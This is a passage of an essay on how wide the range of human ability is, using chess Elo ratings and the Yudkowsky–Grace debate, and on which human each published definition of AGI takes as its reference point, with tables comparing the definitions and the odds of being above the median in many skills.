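Wechsler similarly believed that a genius differs only slightly in capacity from a merely superior person, but that this slight difference leads to a vast difference in what they produce. Stephenson concluded from the small ratios that most people with good intelligence and sound training could become mathematicians or physicists, and that they give up too easily. I think that goes too far if Wechsler is right, because a small gap in capacity that leads to a large gap in results is still a serious obstacle.

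Pay often depends on rank, so it can exaggerate small differences in ability just as concert programs do.

Unlike skill, output can also be added up across people. Ten scientists who each write one paper a year produce as many papers as a colleague who writes ten. But a thousand people who cannot compose do not equal one Beethoven, just as Kurzweil's hundred shoppers did not equal one engineer.

### A champion and a beginner at chess

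Chess players have a scale based on who beats whom. The physicist Arpad Elo devised it, and it gives each player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If one player's rating is higher than another's by *d*, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With equal ratings, the expected score is 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of 10 to 1. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

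AI Impacts gives a conservative human range in chess of about 800 Elo points for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion. Each 400-point lead multiplies the stronger player's odds by 10, so a 2,000-point lead gives the champion odds of 100,000 to 1. This figure assumes that the Elo formula still holds across such a large gap. Champions and beginners almost never meet in rated games, and nobody has played the hundreds of thousands of games needed to check it.

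Dividing the champion's rating by the beginner's gives 3.5, but this ratio is meaningless and can't be compared with Wechsler's, because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would lower the ratio to 2.1 without changing any predicted game result.

Another way to compare the two players is by the quality of their moves. A strong chess program can estimate, in pawns, how much worse each move is than the best one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the champion loses a tenth of a pawn per move on average and the beginner loses a whole pawn. Measured by average loss, the champion is ten times as accurate. Suppose also that the worst possible play would lose five pawns per move. The beginner avoids 80 percent of that loss and the champion avoids 98 percent, so by this measure the champion is only about 1.2 times as good.

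A simplified version of chess shows how such a modest advantage can lead to near-certain victory. In this version, the players fight many small skirmishes, each worth a point, and the first to get ten points ahead wins. If the champion wins 76 percent of the skirmishes, the odds in each are a little over 3 to 1. The odds of winning the game are that ratio raised to the tenth power, or about 100,000 to 1. Real chess is less orderly, and one blunder can decide a game. But a threefold advantage in each small step, well within the range of Wechsler's ratios, is enough to produce the whole Elo gap between a beginner and a champion.

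In a game with dice, a weak player sometimes beats a strong one by luck, so the same difference in skill produces a smaller difference in rating than it would without dice. Differences in taste would have a similar effect in music if listeners heard two pieces at a time and chose the one they preferred. If one listener in eleven preferred a student's piece to Beethoven's, for whatever reason, Beethoven would lead by only 400 points, and that lead would partly reflect how much listeners' tastes differ, not only how much better Beethoven was.

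### From the "village idiot" to Einstein

Researchers who study the future of AI have also argued about how wide the human range is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, started the argument with a diagram he used in lectures and described in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). It shows a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left of a line that continues far to the right, toward imaginary minds such as a computer the size of Jupiter. In everyday life, he wrote, the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein.

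The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". The diagram has no units, so it is hard to say who was right. Yudkowsky does name a scale in the text, where he calls the distance from the village idiot to Einstein "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thought Einstein's advantages might come from minor genetic differences. But a mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so shared parts don't show that two minds are close in ability.

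The diagram became influential because it seemed to imply that if the human range is tiny, an AI that reaches the bottom of it should soon reach the top. Matthew Barnett's *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying, "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station." The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the idea with imaginary dates in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). An AI that reached mouse level in 2020 and chimp level in 2030 might match the average person on January 1, 2040 and Einstein the next day.

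Alexander had found this convincing, but changed his mind after reading the evidence collected by Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts. They argue that the human range is large compared with the space below it. On most tasks, human performance goes down to zero, since a person in a coma fails at nearly everything, and there are people at every level between no ability and world champion. Machines have also crossed this range slowly in board games. Chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner to world champion, as Grace (2015) notes in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*.

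AI Impacts admits that most of its cases are board games and that other skills may differ. Its comparison of runners also somewhat overstates the gap. It says the fastest runners cover a mile at four times the speed of mediocre ones, but at a quarter of record speed a mile takes about fifteen minutes, which is a brisk walking pace.

For skills like chess and composing, there may be almost nothing below the human range. A mouse cannot play chess at all, and Alexander suspected that the worst human players are nearly as bad as it is possible to be. Similarly, mice, chimpanzees and most human adults have composed nothing, so humans span nearly all of a composing scale that starts at zero.

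Alexander also tried to compare species by brain size. The encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. It rises fivefold from mouse to chimp and threefold from chimp to human, so the first gap is larger as a ratio. The second gap is larger as a difference, at 5 compared with 2. Alexander did not know which measure to use, and no fact about brains shows which is right.

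Alexander's figures for brain volume have the same problem. In a sample of 46 men, volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters, while chimps' brains measure 275 to 500. The men's range of 450 cubic centimeters is not much less than the 550 between the smallest of their brains and the largest chimp brain. But the men look much more alike when the volumes are compared as ratios. Their largest brain is 1.4 times the size of their smallest, which is 2.1 times the size of the largest chimp brain. Brain volume is also a crude guide to ability, as Alexander says.

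### Whether similar brains imply similar ability

Yudkowsky's strongest point is that people's brains are nearly identical in design. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, accepts this but denies that we can learn much about AI from it, because the smartest people may have better-working copies of the same design.

She asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some can go hundreds of miles per hour, and others barely crawl because something in them is broken. An inventor has a homemade car that is slower than all of them. Reaching two miles per hour would not mean that it will soon be as fast as the best, because the inventor still has to do all the design work that makes a rocket car fast. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all of that work, and an afternoon of repairs could restore it.

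Grace also argues from evolution. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If many of them affect the brain, people will always vary in intelligence, by an amount that depends on how fast mutations arise and how strongly selection acts against them. This variation would exist whether improving on the human brain was easy or nearly impossible, so it is poor evidence about how hard it is to improve a machine.

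Grace points out that a dead person's brain can also look very much like a living one. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, the most important feature of a living one. Grace agreed and said this was her point, because a superficial likeness can hide an important difference.

The same reader asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of one design. Grace thought this unlikely, because the best AI at any time is by definition the best that people have managed to build, and it would be odd to have a good design but only broken copies of it. Her reply looks weaker now, because AI developers have since made large gains by training broadly similar networks with more data and computing power. But her main argument still holds, since those gains took money and years of work and did not come from repairing something broken.

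### Learning speed and learned skill

Barnett thought both sides had confused how well people can learn with how much they have learned. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would easily beat Barnett even while blindfolded, but Carlsen had played for several hours a day since he was five, and Barnett had hardly played at all. It would be fairer to compare Carlsen with other experts who had practiced as much as he had, and Barnett expected that gap to be much smaller.

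He offers two versions of the claim. One is that people with the same background knowledge and motivation learn new tasks at roughly equal rates. The other is that most people could learn anything the best people can, if they really tried. A mouse could never learn chess, and no person could learn to play it in 90 dimensions.

The program AlphaGo played Go better than the champion Lee Sedol, whom it beat in 2016, but it learned the game far more slowly. By Barnett's figures, AlphaGo needed about a hundred million games to reach Lee's level, while Lee had played about 50,000 in his life.

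Evidence about people supports Barnett only in part. Non-musicians took at most eight hours to catch up with classical musicians at hearing pitch differences, as he would predict. However, violinists with the same hours of practice still differ greatly in skill, and the largest ratio Stephenson listed, 3.81, came from a learning test. People's learning speeds do not seem to fall within an especially narrow range, although a ratio of about four is tiny compared with odds of 100,000 to 1.

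Barnett allows for some of this with Grace's idea of broken parts. If somebody tries as hard as possible and still cannot learn calculus, he attributes this to a learning deficit. He expects people without any deficits to be extremely similar, but says that no such people exist. That makes the claim very hard to test, because any slow learner can be said to have a broken part.

### Which claims conflict

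Much of this dispute arises because the claims use different scales. Yudkowsky's diagram is mostly about the space above Einstein, while AI Impacts compares the human range with the space below it and does not address how far above people intelligence could go. Einstein could be far above the village idiot and still far below a possible machine. People with similarly designed brains can also perform very differently, and people who learn at similar speeds can differ enormously in what they know.

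Hofstadter may have doubted that minds far beyond Einstein's were possible, in which case he and Yudkowsky really disagreed, but his one remark is too short to tell.

The clearest conflict is over how fast an AI should cross the human range. Bostrom expects it to cross quickly because he thinks the range is short, but Grace denies that anyone can infer this from the similarity of human brains. The record in board games supports her. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, though he did not withdraw his claim about the space above the human range.

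Grace's argument also limits what her own side can conclude. If mutations would make people vary no matter how hard it is to build better minds, then a wide human range doesn't prove that machines will cross it slowly. Nor does the similarity of human brains prove that they will cross it quickly. A forecaster needs to know how much work it takes to get a machine from one human level to another, and the only direct evidence is how long machines have taken to do it.

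## Which human the definitions of AGI choose

The distance between two human levels matters to a forecaster only if people use the same words for different levels. Kurzweil's second premise implies that they can, because "human level" does not specify a point in the human range. Published definitions of AGI support him. Some use a typical person as the standard, others use an educated adult, a paid worker or an expert, and some do not specify which human they mean.

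Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. In music, "the average human" could mean the average adult, who has never composed anything, or the average composer. Conditions matter too, since a composer will write a better piece with a week and a piano than with ten minutes and a pencil.

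### The typical person

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technologies. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularized it among computer scientists, describing a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), Legg and his colleagues reviewed nine definitions and objected that his and Goertzel's leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?"

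"Typically" here can mean that the machine must do the tasks most people can do, or that it must do each task as well as the typical person who does it. Most people have never learned to compose, so a machine that could not compose might still qualify on the first reading. On the second, it would have to compose about as well as a typical composer.

Gary Marcus defined AGI as a flexible and general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He added five tasks to make this testable, but they require very different levels of skill. Most adults can do two of them, following a film and following a novel. Many can cook competently in a kitchen they don't know. Very few professional programmers could write 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and turning mathematicians' proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form takes a specialist. The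 tasks make the definition clearer, but "human intelligence" means a moviegoer's ability in one task and a trained logician's in another.

### The paid worker

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The natural comparison is with the people who do the work now, since employers would otherwise pay them. But the definition doesn't specify which humans, and a machine could outperform most humans at tuning pianos and still be worse than every professional piano tuner.

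Even if "humans" means workers, the charter does not specify whether the machine must beat the typical worker or the best one. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's definition to the 99th percentile of skilled adults and Legg's to the 50th. The 99th percentile is a reasonable reading of OpenAI's definition if the goal is to replace nearly everyone in an occupation, but it is just as reasonable to read "outperform humans" as outperforming the median worker.

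Morris and colleagues like the charter's focus on what a system can do, and they note that economic value could serve as a measure. But they object that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value. Composing, for example, is a tiny share of paid work, so a machine could meet the charter's definition without writing any music. A composer's income is also a poor measure of the quality of the music, because a writer of advertising jingles may earn more than a better composer of string quartets.

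Other economic definitions don't mention people. They set a profit target, which is precise but has little to do with human ability. Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues place his idea at about the level of the median skilled adult, which seems too low, since few investors or business owners could make ten times their money that quickly. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but rejects this approach because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

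### The expert

Some definitions set the bar at expert level. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes partial from full AGI. Partial AGI performs most tasks at human expert level, with significant but limited autonomy. Full AGI can autonomously perform roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, learns efficiently, and transfers knowledge between tasks. Superintelligence exceeds the collective expertise of humanity.

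Both kinds of AGI use the expert as the reference point, so they differ mainly in breadth and independence. But "expert composer" could mean anyone from a recent conservatory graduate to Beethoven. Replacing "human" with "expert" removes most of the lower part of the range of ability but still leaves a wide range.

### Levels instead of a single line

Morris and colleagues propose several reference points, so people don't have to agree on a single one. They compare their scheme to the standard levels of driving automation, which let engineers and regulators discuss partly automated cars without first agreeing on what counts as self-driving. The scheme rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard).

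| Level | Performance required | Examples in one narrow area |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
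| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100 percent of humans | Stockfish, AlphaFold |

A general system's level is the highest one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI must therefore match the median skilled adult on most of them, though it may be much better at some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, which made them Emerging AGI overall. They thought Competent AGI was the closest match for many earlier definitions of AGI. They did not propose a benchmark, and they said only that the share of tasks that counts as "most" would probably be very high but less than 100 percent.

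Morris and colleagues originally called the fourth level "Virtuoso AGI" but now consider "Exceptional" a better description. The old name fits poorly in music. If a million people play the violin, 10,000 of them are at or above the 99th percentile, and only a small fraction of those would be virtuosos in the usual sense.

### Who counts as a skilled composer

The percentiles for levels 2 to 4 refer to "adults who possess the relevant skill". Morris and colleagues give the example of writing in English, where they compare the machine with adults who are literate and fluent in English. This works well enough because most adults in an English-speaking country can read and write. It also works for singing, because nearly everyone can sing a little. In Pfordresher and Demorest's singing test, people who had taken private lessons did only moderately better than people who hadn't, so the choice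 of population affects the target but doesn't change it drastically.

For composing, the choice of human matters a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city has a million adults, of whom 100,000 have written at least one song, 10,000 compose regularly and 500 make a living from composing. Suppose also, as a simplification, that everyone in each smaller group composes better than everyone outside it. The table shows how high a machine would have to rank among the city's adults to reach each level.

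| Population treated as skilled | Competent (50th percentile) | Expert (90th) | Exceptional (99th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | top 500,000 | top 100,000 | top 10,000 |
| Have written a song | top 50,000 | top 10,000 | top 1,000 |
| Compose regularly | top 5,000 | top 1,000 | top 100 |
| Compose for a living | top 250 | top 50 | top 5 |

A machine that composed as well as the thousandth-best person in the city would be Exceptional compared with people who have written a song and Expert compared with people who compose regularly. Compared with professionals, it would fall below Competent, because all 500 of them would be better. Its rating could therefore range from below Competent to Exceptional, depending on the comparison group and on small changes in its rank.

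If a share *s* of adults have a skill, and all of them are better at it than everyone else, then the *p*th percentile among skilled adults is at percentile 100 − *s*(100 − *p*) among all adults. For example, if 1 percent of adults compose regularly, the median composer is at the 99.5th percentile of all adults. The median skilled person ranks further above the median adult when the skill is rarer.

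The example of literate adults suggests a loose reading, in which anyone who can write a song counts as skilled. But then an "Expert" composer would only have to be better than 90% of people who have written a song, including many teenagers who wrote one for a friend. The strict reading fits the word "Expert", but someone then has to decide how professional a composer must be to count as skilled.

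Morris and colleagues are inconsistent about which people they compare AI with. They define Expert as the 90th percentile of adults who possess the skill, but they rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert because its images are better than "most people are able to draw". That is a lower standard, because most people draw badly. By the same reasoning, a program that wrote a passable waltz would be an Expert composer, since most people cannot write one.

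*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) drops the word "skilled" from its summary of the levels. It defines each level by the portion of people that a system outperforms, with "competent" meaning more than 50 percent. By that definition, any program that writes a recognizable tune is a competent composer. The summary also rates the Go program AlphaGo as superhuman, one level higher than Morris and colleagues do.

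### An educated sample

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included Legg and Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author of the levels, proposed a different population. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing machines with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. The team wants a wide sample to see the full range of human ability. They require adulthood and schooling because many real-world tasks need knowledge and abilities that people fully develop only with both.

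In this method, researchers first test the AI on tasks covering ten mental faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They then give the same tasks to the human sample, with the same instructions and access to tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the AI outperforms in each faculty. A system may score below the median in some faculties or above it in all ten. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

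This solves much of the difficulty with the word "skilled". Researchers can recruit a representative sample of high-school graduates, and two teams who did so would get roughly the same population. The requirement of equal conditions also answers Aguilera Briones's question about access. However, Burnell and colleagues do not say which percentile makes a system an AGI. They think a system lagging behind people in even one faculty would not match the generality of human intelligence, but they do not specify whether "behind people" means behind the median.

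A broad sample also provides very little information about rare skills. If 1 percent of high-school graduates compose regularly, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten composers and almost certainly nobody of Beethoven's ability. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human capabilities. They also would not require a system to beat the best person in the sample, because it is difficult to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum, which one more gifted person could change.

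Their list of abilities mostly avoids this problem because it concentrates on those that nearly everyone has. The section on hearing includes detecting pitch and perceiving rhythm, but the section on producing sound covers only speech, not singing, playing or composing. Burnell and colleagues consider creativity hard to measure objectively, partly because the quality of a creative work is subjective. They propose testing abilities that contribute to creativity, such as mental flexibility and problem solving. This is sensible for a sample of the general public, but a machine could get an excellent profile without making any music.

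### The well-educated adult and the scoring of music

Hendrycks and 32 coauthors, including Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. They chose an individual adult to exclude two other standards. One is the combined knowledge of all educated people, which would be superhuman. The other is the specialized know-how that the economy pays for, which they consider separate from human-level intelligence.

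To turn the definition into a score, Hendrycks and colleagues start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups mental abilities together when people who do well on tests of one tend to do well on tests of the others. Psychologists built the theory from more than a century of test results, and most major individual intelligence tests now draw on it. Hendrycks and colleagues divide ability into ten areas worth 10 percent each, and divide each area into narrower abilities worth a few points. A system earns the points for an ability by doing its tasks, and a total of 100 percent counts as AGI.

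They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Area (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
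| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since developers have released much stronger models, but they show how the method works and how little music counts. Of the ten points for auditory processing, four are for transcribing speech, three for the quality of the machine's voice, one for hearing the separate sounds in words, one for rhythm and one for musical judgment. GPT-5 got all four transcription points and two of the three voice points, but scored zero on both musical abilities.

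The rhythm tasks include repeating a short pattern, continuing a drumbeat and saying whether two rhythms are the same. For musical judgment, the machine might have to say which of two piano notes is higher or which chord clashes more. It might also have to find what is odd about a version of the 20th Century Fox fanfare, or say whether a soprano in a Mozart aria is singing very slowly. The tests should not require musical jargon, and none of the examples involves composing.

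This standard is low compared with human musical ability. The average non-musician can hear pitch differences less than half the size of the step between neighboring piano notes, so nearly all adults, except some with amusia, could say which note is higher. A well-educated adult with amusia might lose the point for musical judgment and score below 100 percent, although nobody would deny that such a person has general intelligence.

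Hendrycks and colleagues give no numerical pass mark for either musical ability, but they do for speech recognition. The model must get fewer than 5.83 percent of words wrong on a standard set of clear recordings and fewer than 12.69 percent on a harder set, which they describe as human-level. For speed, they use the average performance of a well-educated adult as the standard. For factual accuracy, they require the model to give false answers to fewer than 5 percent of the questions on the SimpleQA test without looking anything up, and they cite no human score for comparison.

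The required level therefore differs greatly between abilities. Almost everyone can easily tell two piano notes apart, but many people with university degrees could not solve a calculus problem in the mathematics section. The total score combines points from a test near the bottom of the human range with points from others well above the middle. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this when they write that a score of 100 percent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, and that a college degree would not be enough.

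That concession changes the definition. A typical graduate would score less than 100 percent, so a machine that matched the typical graduate in every respect would be an AGI by the definition's wording but would fail its test. The tests are still useful because they show which tasks a system can and cannot do, and where they have numerical pass marks, two graders should agree on the result. But this precision comes from the tests rather than from the "well-educated adult", which now mostly describes their general difficulty.

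### Whether AI already matches an ordinary person

Aguilera Briones applied several types of definition to the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, under graded levels, and under definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Judging it under economic definitions would require evidence about replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the details are open to dispute, but the same systems can clearly meet one definition and fail another.

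In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a similar claim in the journal *Nature*, arguing that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already have human-level general intelligence. They began with a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can. Their case depends on judging machines and people by the same standard. We accept that ordinary people have general intelligence although no one is perfect or can do everything, so in their view it would be unfair to demand perfection or universal mastery from a machine.

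Erika Johnson's account of the essay for their university describes three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly enough to pass a Turing test. The second includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and his coauthors judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers, which is more than most people manage. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that we credit people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence".

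These definitions effectively set the reference point at the lowest level of ability that we would still call general intelligence in a person. For music, this answers Kurzweil's question clearly. A machine doesn't have to compose at all, let alone as well as Beethoven, because most adults have never composed anything and are still generally intelligent. Anyone who makes great art or science a condition of general intelligence has to explain why it doesn't exclude nearly everyone.

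The same fairness can also count against the machine. An ordinary adult will not win an olympiad medal, but she will remember tomorrow what she learned at work today. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new information over days. Under a lenient standard, a machine can lack rare abilities but not abilities that almost everyone has. A medal cannot make up for those if the definition is doing almost everything that a person can do. Newer models may do better on memory, but the argument depends on that improvement, and evidence from the second tier does not show it.

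In a related reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro object that high benchmark scores are not the same as flexibility in the real world. In a summary quoted in *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro argues that claims of AGI move the definition of general intelligence away from robustness and reliability and toward matching people's behavior on benchmarks. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* acknowledges in its abstract that language models have solved some open problems in mathematics. The three critics therefore want machines to cope with unfamiliar situations, as ordinary people have to, rather than to reach higher peaks of performance.

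In one version of this objection, critics point out that children learn concepts from few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. Chen and his coauthors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. This is a good reply when judging how well someone plays chess, but a weaker one when predicting how they would do at a game they have never seen, where the faster learner has an obvious advantage.

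In the comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that the essay changes its standard. It defines AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but when critics object that some of these tasks require a body, it calls the objection anthropocentric. Story replies that an alien without a body might well be intelligent and still not have AGI as the essay defines it. Limiting the definition to tasks that need no body, as Morris and colleagues do, would remove the inconsistency. But its authors would then have to admit that they had chosen the tasks, and playing the violin would not be among them.

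Other critics would reject the conclusion regardless of which human the authors chose. The philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that a big enough table of prepared answers could in principle pass any typed test without being intelligent. On his view, we are entitled to consider how an answer came about, just as a shopper who knows that there is fake fruit around should look more carefully at an apple. *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026) argues that intelligence is our only explanation for people's cognitive behavior, whereas the known way language models predict text is enough to explain their behavior. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the essay's claim to functionalism, a theory that identifies minds by what they do.

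These objections concern what intelligence is, and a machine that composed better than Beethoven would not answer them. They matter little for forecasting what machines will be able to do, because a table of prepared answers that could do any job would still put people out of work.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply on a blog, comes closest to Kurzweil's point. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense and not in another. Chen and his coauthors accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but they think we can recognize clear cases without one, such as a person, who has human-level intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't. Those cases are less helpful for judging a language model, which is disputed precisely because it is far above most people at some things and below them at others.

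### Definitions that drop the human

A definition can also avoid choosing a human by leaving people out. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical conditions for each level. To reach the first level above fixed automation, for example, a system must use at least three tools and succeed at least 60 percent of the time when conditions change slightly. "Baby AGI" requires, among other things, a set rate of improvement in several domains. The scale's users still have to pick some of the thresholds, but they can publish them in advance and don't have to agree on what a skilled adult is.

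*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects humans as the standard for a different reason. It argues that people are not general, because our limited time, memory and attention let us handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Their reply suggests another possible standard, what a human brain could learn in principle, but no person has reached it and nobody can measure it.

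Defining AGI by a numerical threshold instead of a comparison with people removes the ambiguity about which people are meant. But meeting the threshold doesn't show whether the machine could replace a film composer or pass for a student of Chopin's, which is what many people want to know when they ask about human-level AI.

### Where the imprecision goes

The definitions can be compared by what they would require of a machine in Kurzweil's own example.

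| Definition | People compared with | Level required | Composing required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's early definition | People in general | Typical | Probably none |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", probably workers | Better than them | None, if it does most other paid work |
| *Keep the Future Human*, full AGI | Experts | At or beyond expert level | Expert |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Adults with the skill | 50th percentile on most tasks | Median composer, unless composing is among the exceptions |
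| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with a secondary education | Not fixed | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | 100% on a set of tests | None |
| Chen and coauthors | Any generally intelligent person | Lowest that still counts | None |

Under most of these definitions, a machine can be an AGI without composing at all, which is a third answer to Kurzweil's question about Beethoven and the average person. This answer is defensible, because most people don't compose either. But it means that a reader who hears that AGI has arrived can't conclude that machines can now write music as well as people do.

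Legg's definition and OpenAI's charter don't specify which "people" or "humans" they mean. Morris and colleagues use exact percentiles, such as the 50th, but are imprecise about the population those percentiles refer to. This is an improvement for common skills. It may not be one for rare skills such as composing, where the choice between hobbyists and professionals can matter more than the choice between the 50th percentile and the 99th. Burnell and colleagues come closest to specifying the population, but they do so by testing abilities that everyone has and leaving the threshold unspecified.

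A researcher can remove the imprecision completely for a single skill. For example, they could define human-level composing as writing, within one day, a three-minute piano piece that a panel of concert pianists, unaware of who wrote it, ranks above those by at least half of last year's composition graduates from ten named conservatories. Two people using this definition could still disagree about when a machine would meet it, but they would be predicting the same event. Few people would accept it as a definition of human-level composing in general, though, and defining AGI this way would require similar choices for every other skill.

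## Matching people in many domains at once

An exact definition of human-level composing would still leave human-level mathematics or memory undefined. An *ability profile* is the set of levels that one person or system reaches across many skills. Most people's profiles are uneven, and someone strong in music may be weak in mathematics. If we used the same reference point for every skill, such as the median adult or the best human, the resulting profile would match hardly anyone's.

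### How many people are above the median in everything

The share of people who are above the median in all of ten skills depends on how correlated the skills are. If the skills are independent, so that being good at one makes a person no more or less likely to be good at the others, the share is one half multiplied by itself ten times, or 1 in 1,024. If they are perfectly correlated, everyone has the same rank in every skill, and the share is 1 in 2.

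Real skills are somewhere in between. Suppose that scores follow bell curves and that every pair of the ten skills has a correlation of 0.5. Each score, measured from the median, is then the sum of two equally important parts, a general part that is the same for all of a person's skills and a specific part that differs from skill to skill. A person is above the median in a skill if the specific part is greater than the general part with its sign reversed. The ten specific parts and the reversed general part are eleven independent random numbers from the same bell curve, and the person is above the median in all ten skills if the reversed general part is the smallest. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of being above the median in all ten skills is 1 in 11.

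| Relationship between the ten skills | Above the median in all ten | Above the 90th percentile in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Every pair correlated at 0.5 | 1 in 11 | About 1 in 620 |
| Perfectly correlated | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |

Correlation between skills helps less at higher levels. With a correlation of 0.5, two-thirds of the people above the median in one skill are also above it in a second. Only about a third of the top tenth in one skill are also in the top tenth in the second, and only about an eighth of the top hundredth are also in the top hundredth. This is why "as good as the best human in every field" describes nobody. In a town of 1,000 people with ten independent skills, the chance that the same person is the best at all ten is 1 in 10^27. Correlation raises that chance, but nobody has time to reach the top of every field.

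Iverson and Karr (2021), in *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults*, analyzed the scores of 730 healthy American adults on five short tests of working memory, memory for events, mental speed, self-control and flexibility. Of these adults, 11.9 percent scored at or above the median for their age on all five tests. The figure would be 3.1 percent if the tests were independent and 16.7 percent if every correlation between tests were 0.5, so the result fits a typical correlation of about 0.35. With ten such tests, about 1 person in 21 would be above the median on all of them. Only one of the 730 reached the 91st percentile on all five tests, though a third did so on at least one.

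Even well-educated people had weak spots. Among those with at least 16 years of schooling, roughly a college degree, only 17.8 percent scored at or above the median on all five tests, and 54 percent had at least one score in the bottom quarter. A machine that had to match "a well-educated adult" on every test would therefore have to do what most well-educated adults cannot.

It is even rarer to be close to average in everything. In a study for the US Air Force, *The "Average Man"?* (1952), Daniels looked for airmen who were near average on ten body measurements useful for designing clothes, counting roughly the middle 30 percent on each as average. Of 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height, and 302 of those also had an average chest. After six measurements 12 men remained, and after ten there were none. This happened even though body measurements are correlated. If they were independent,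 only one or two men would have remained after six.

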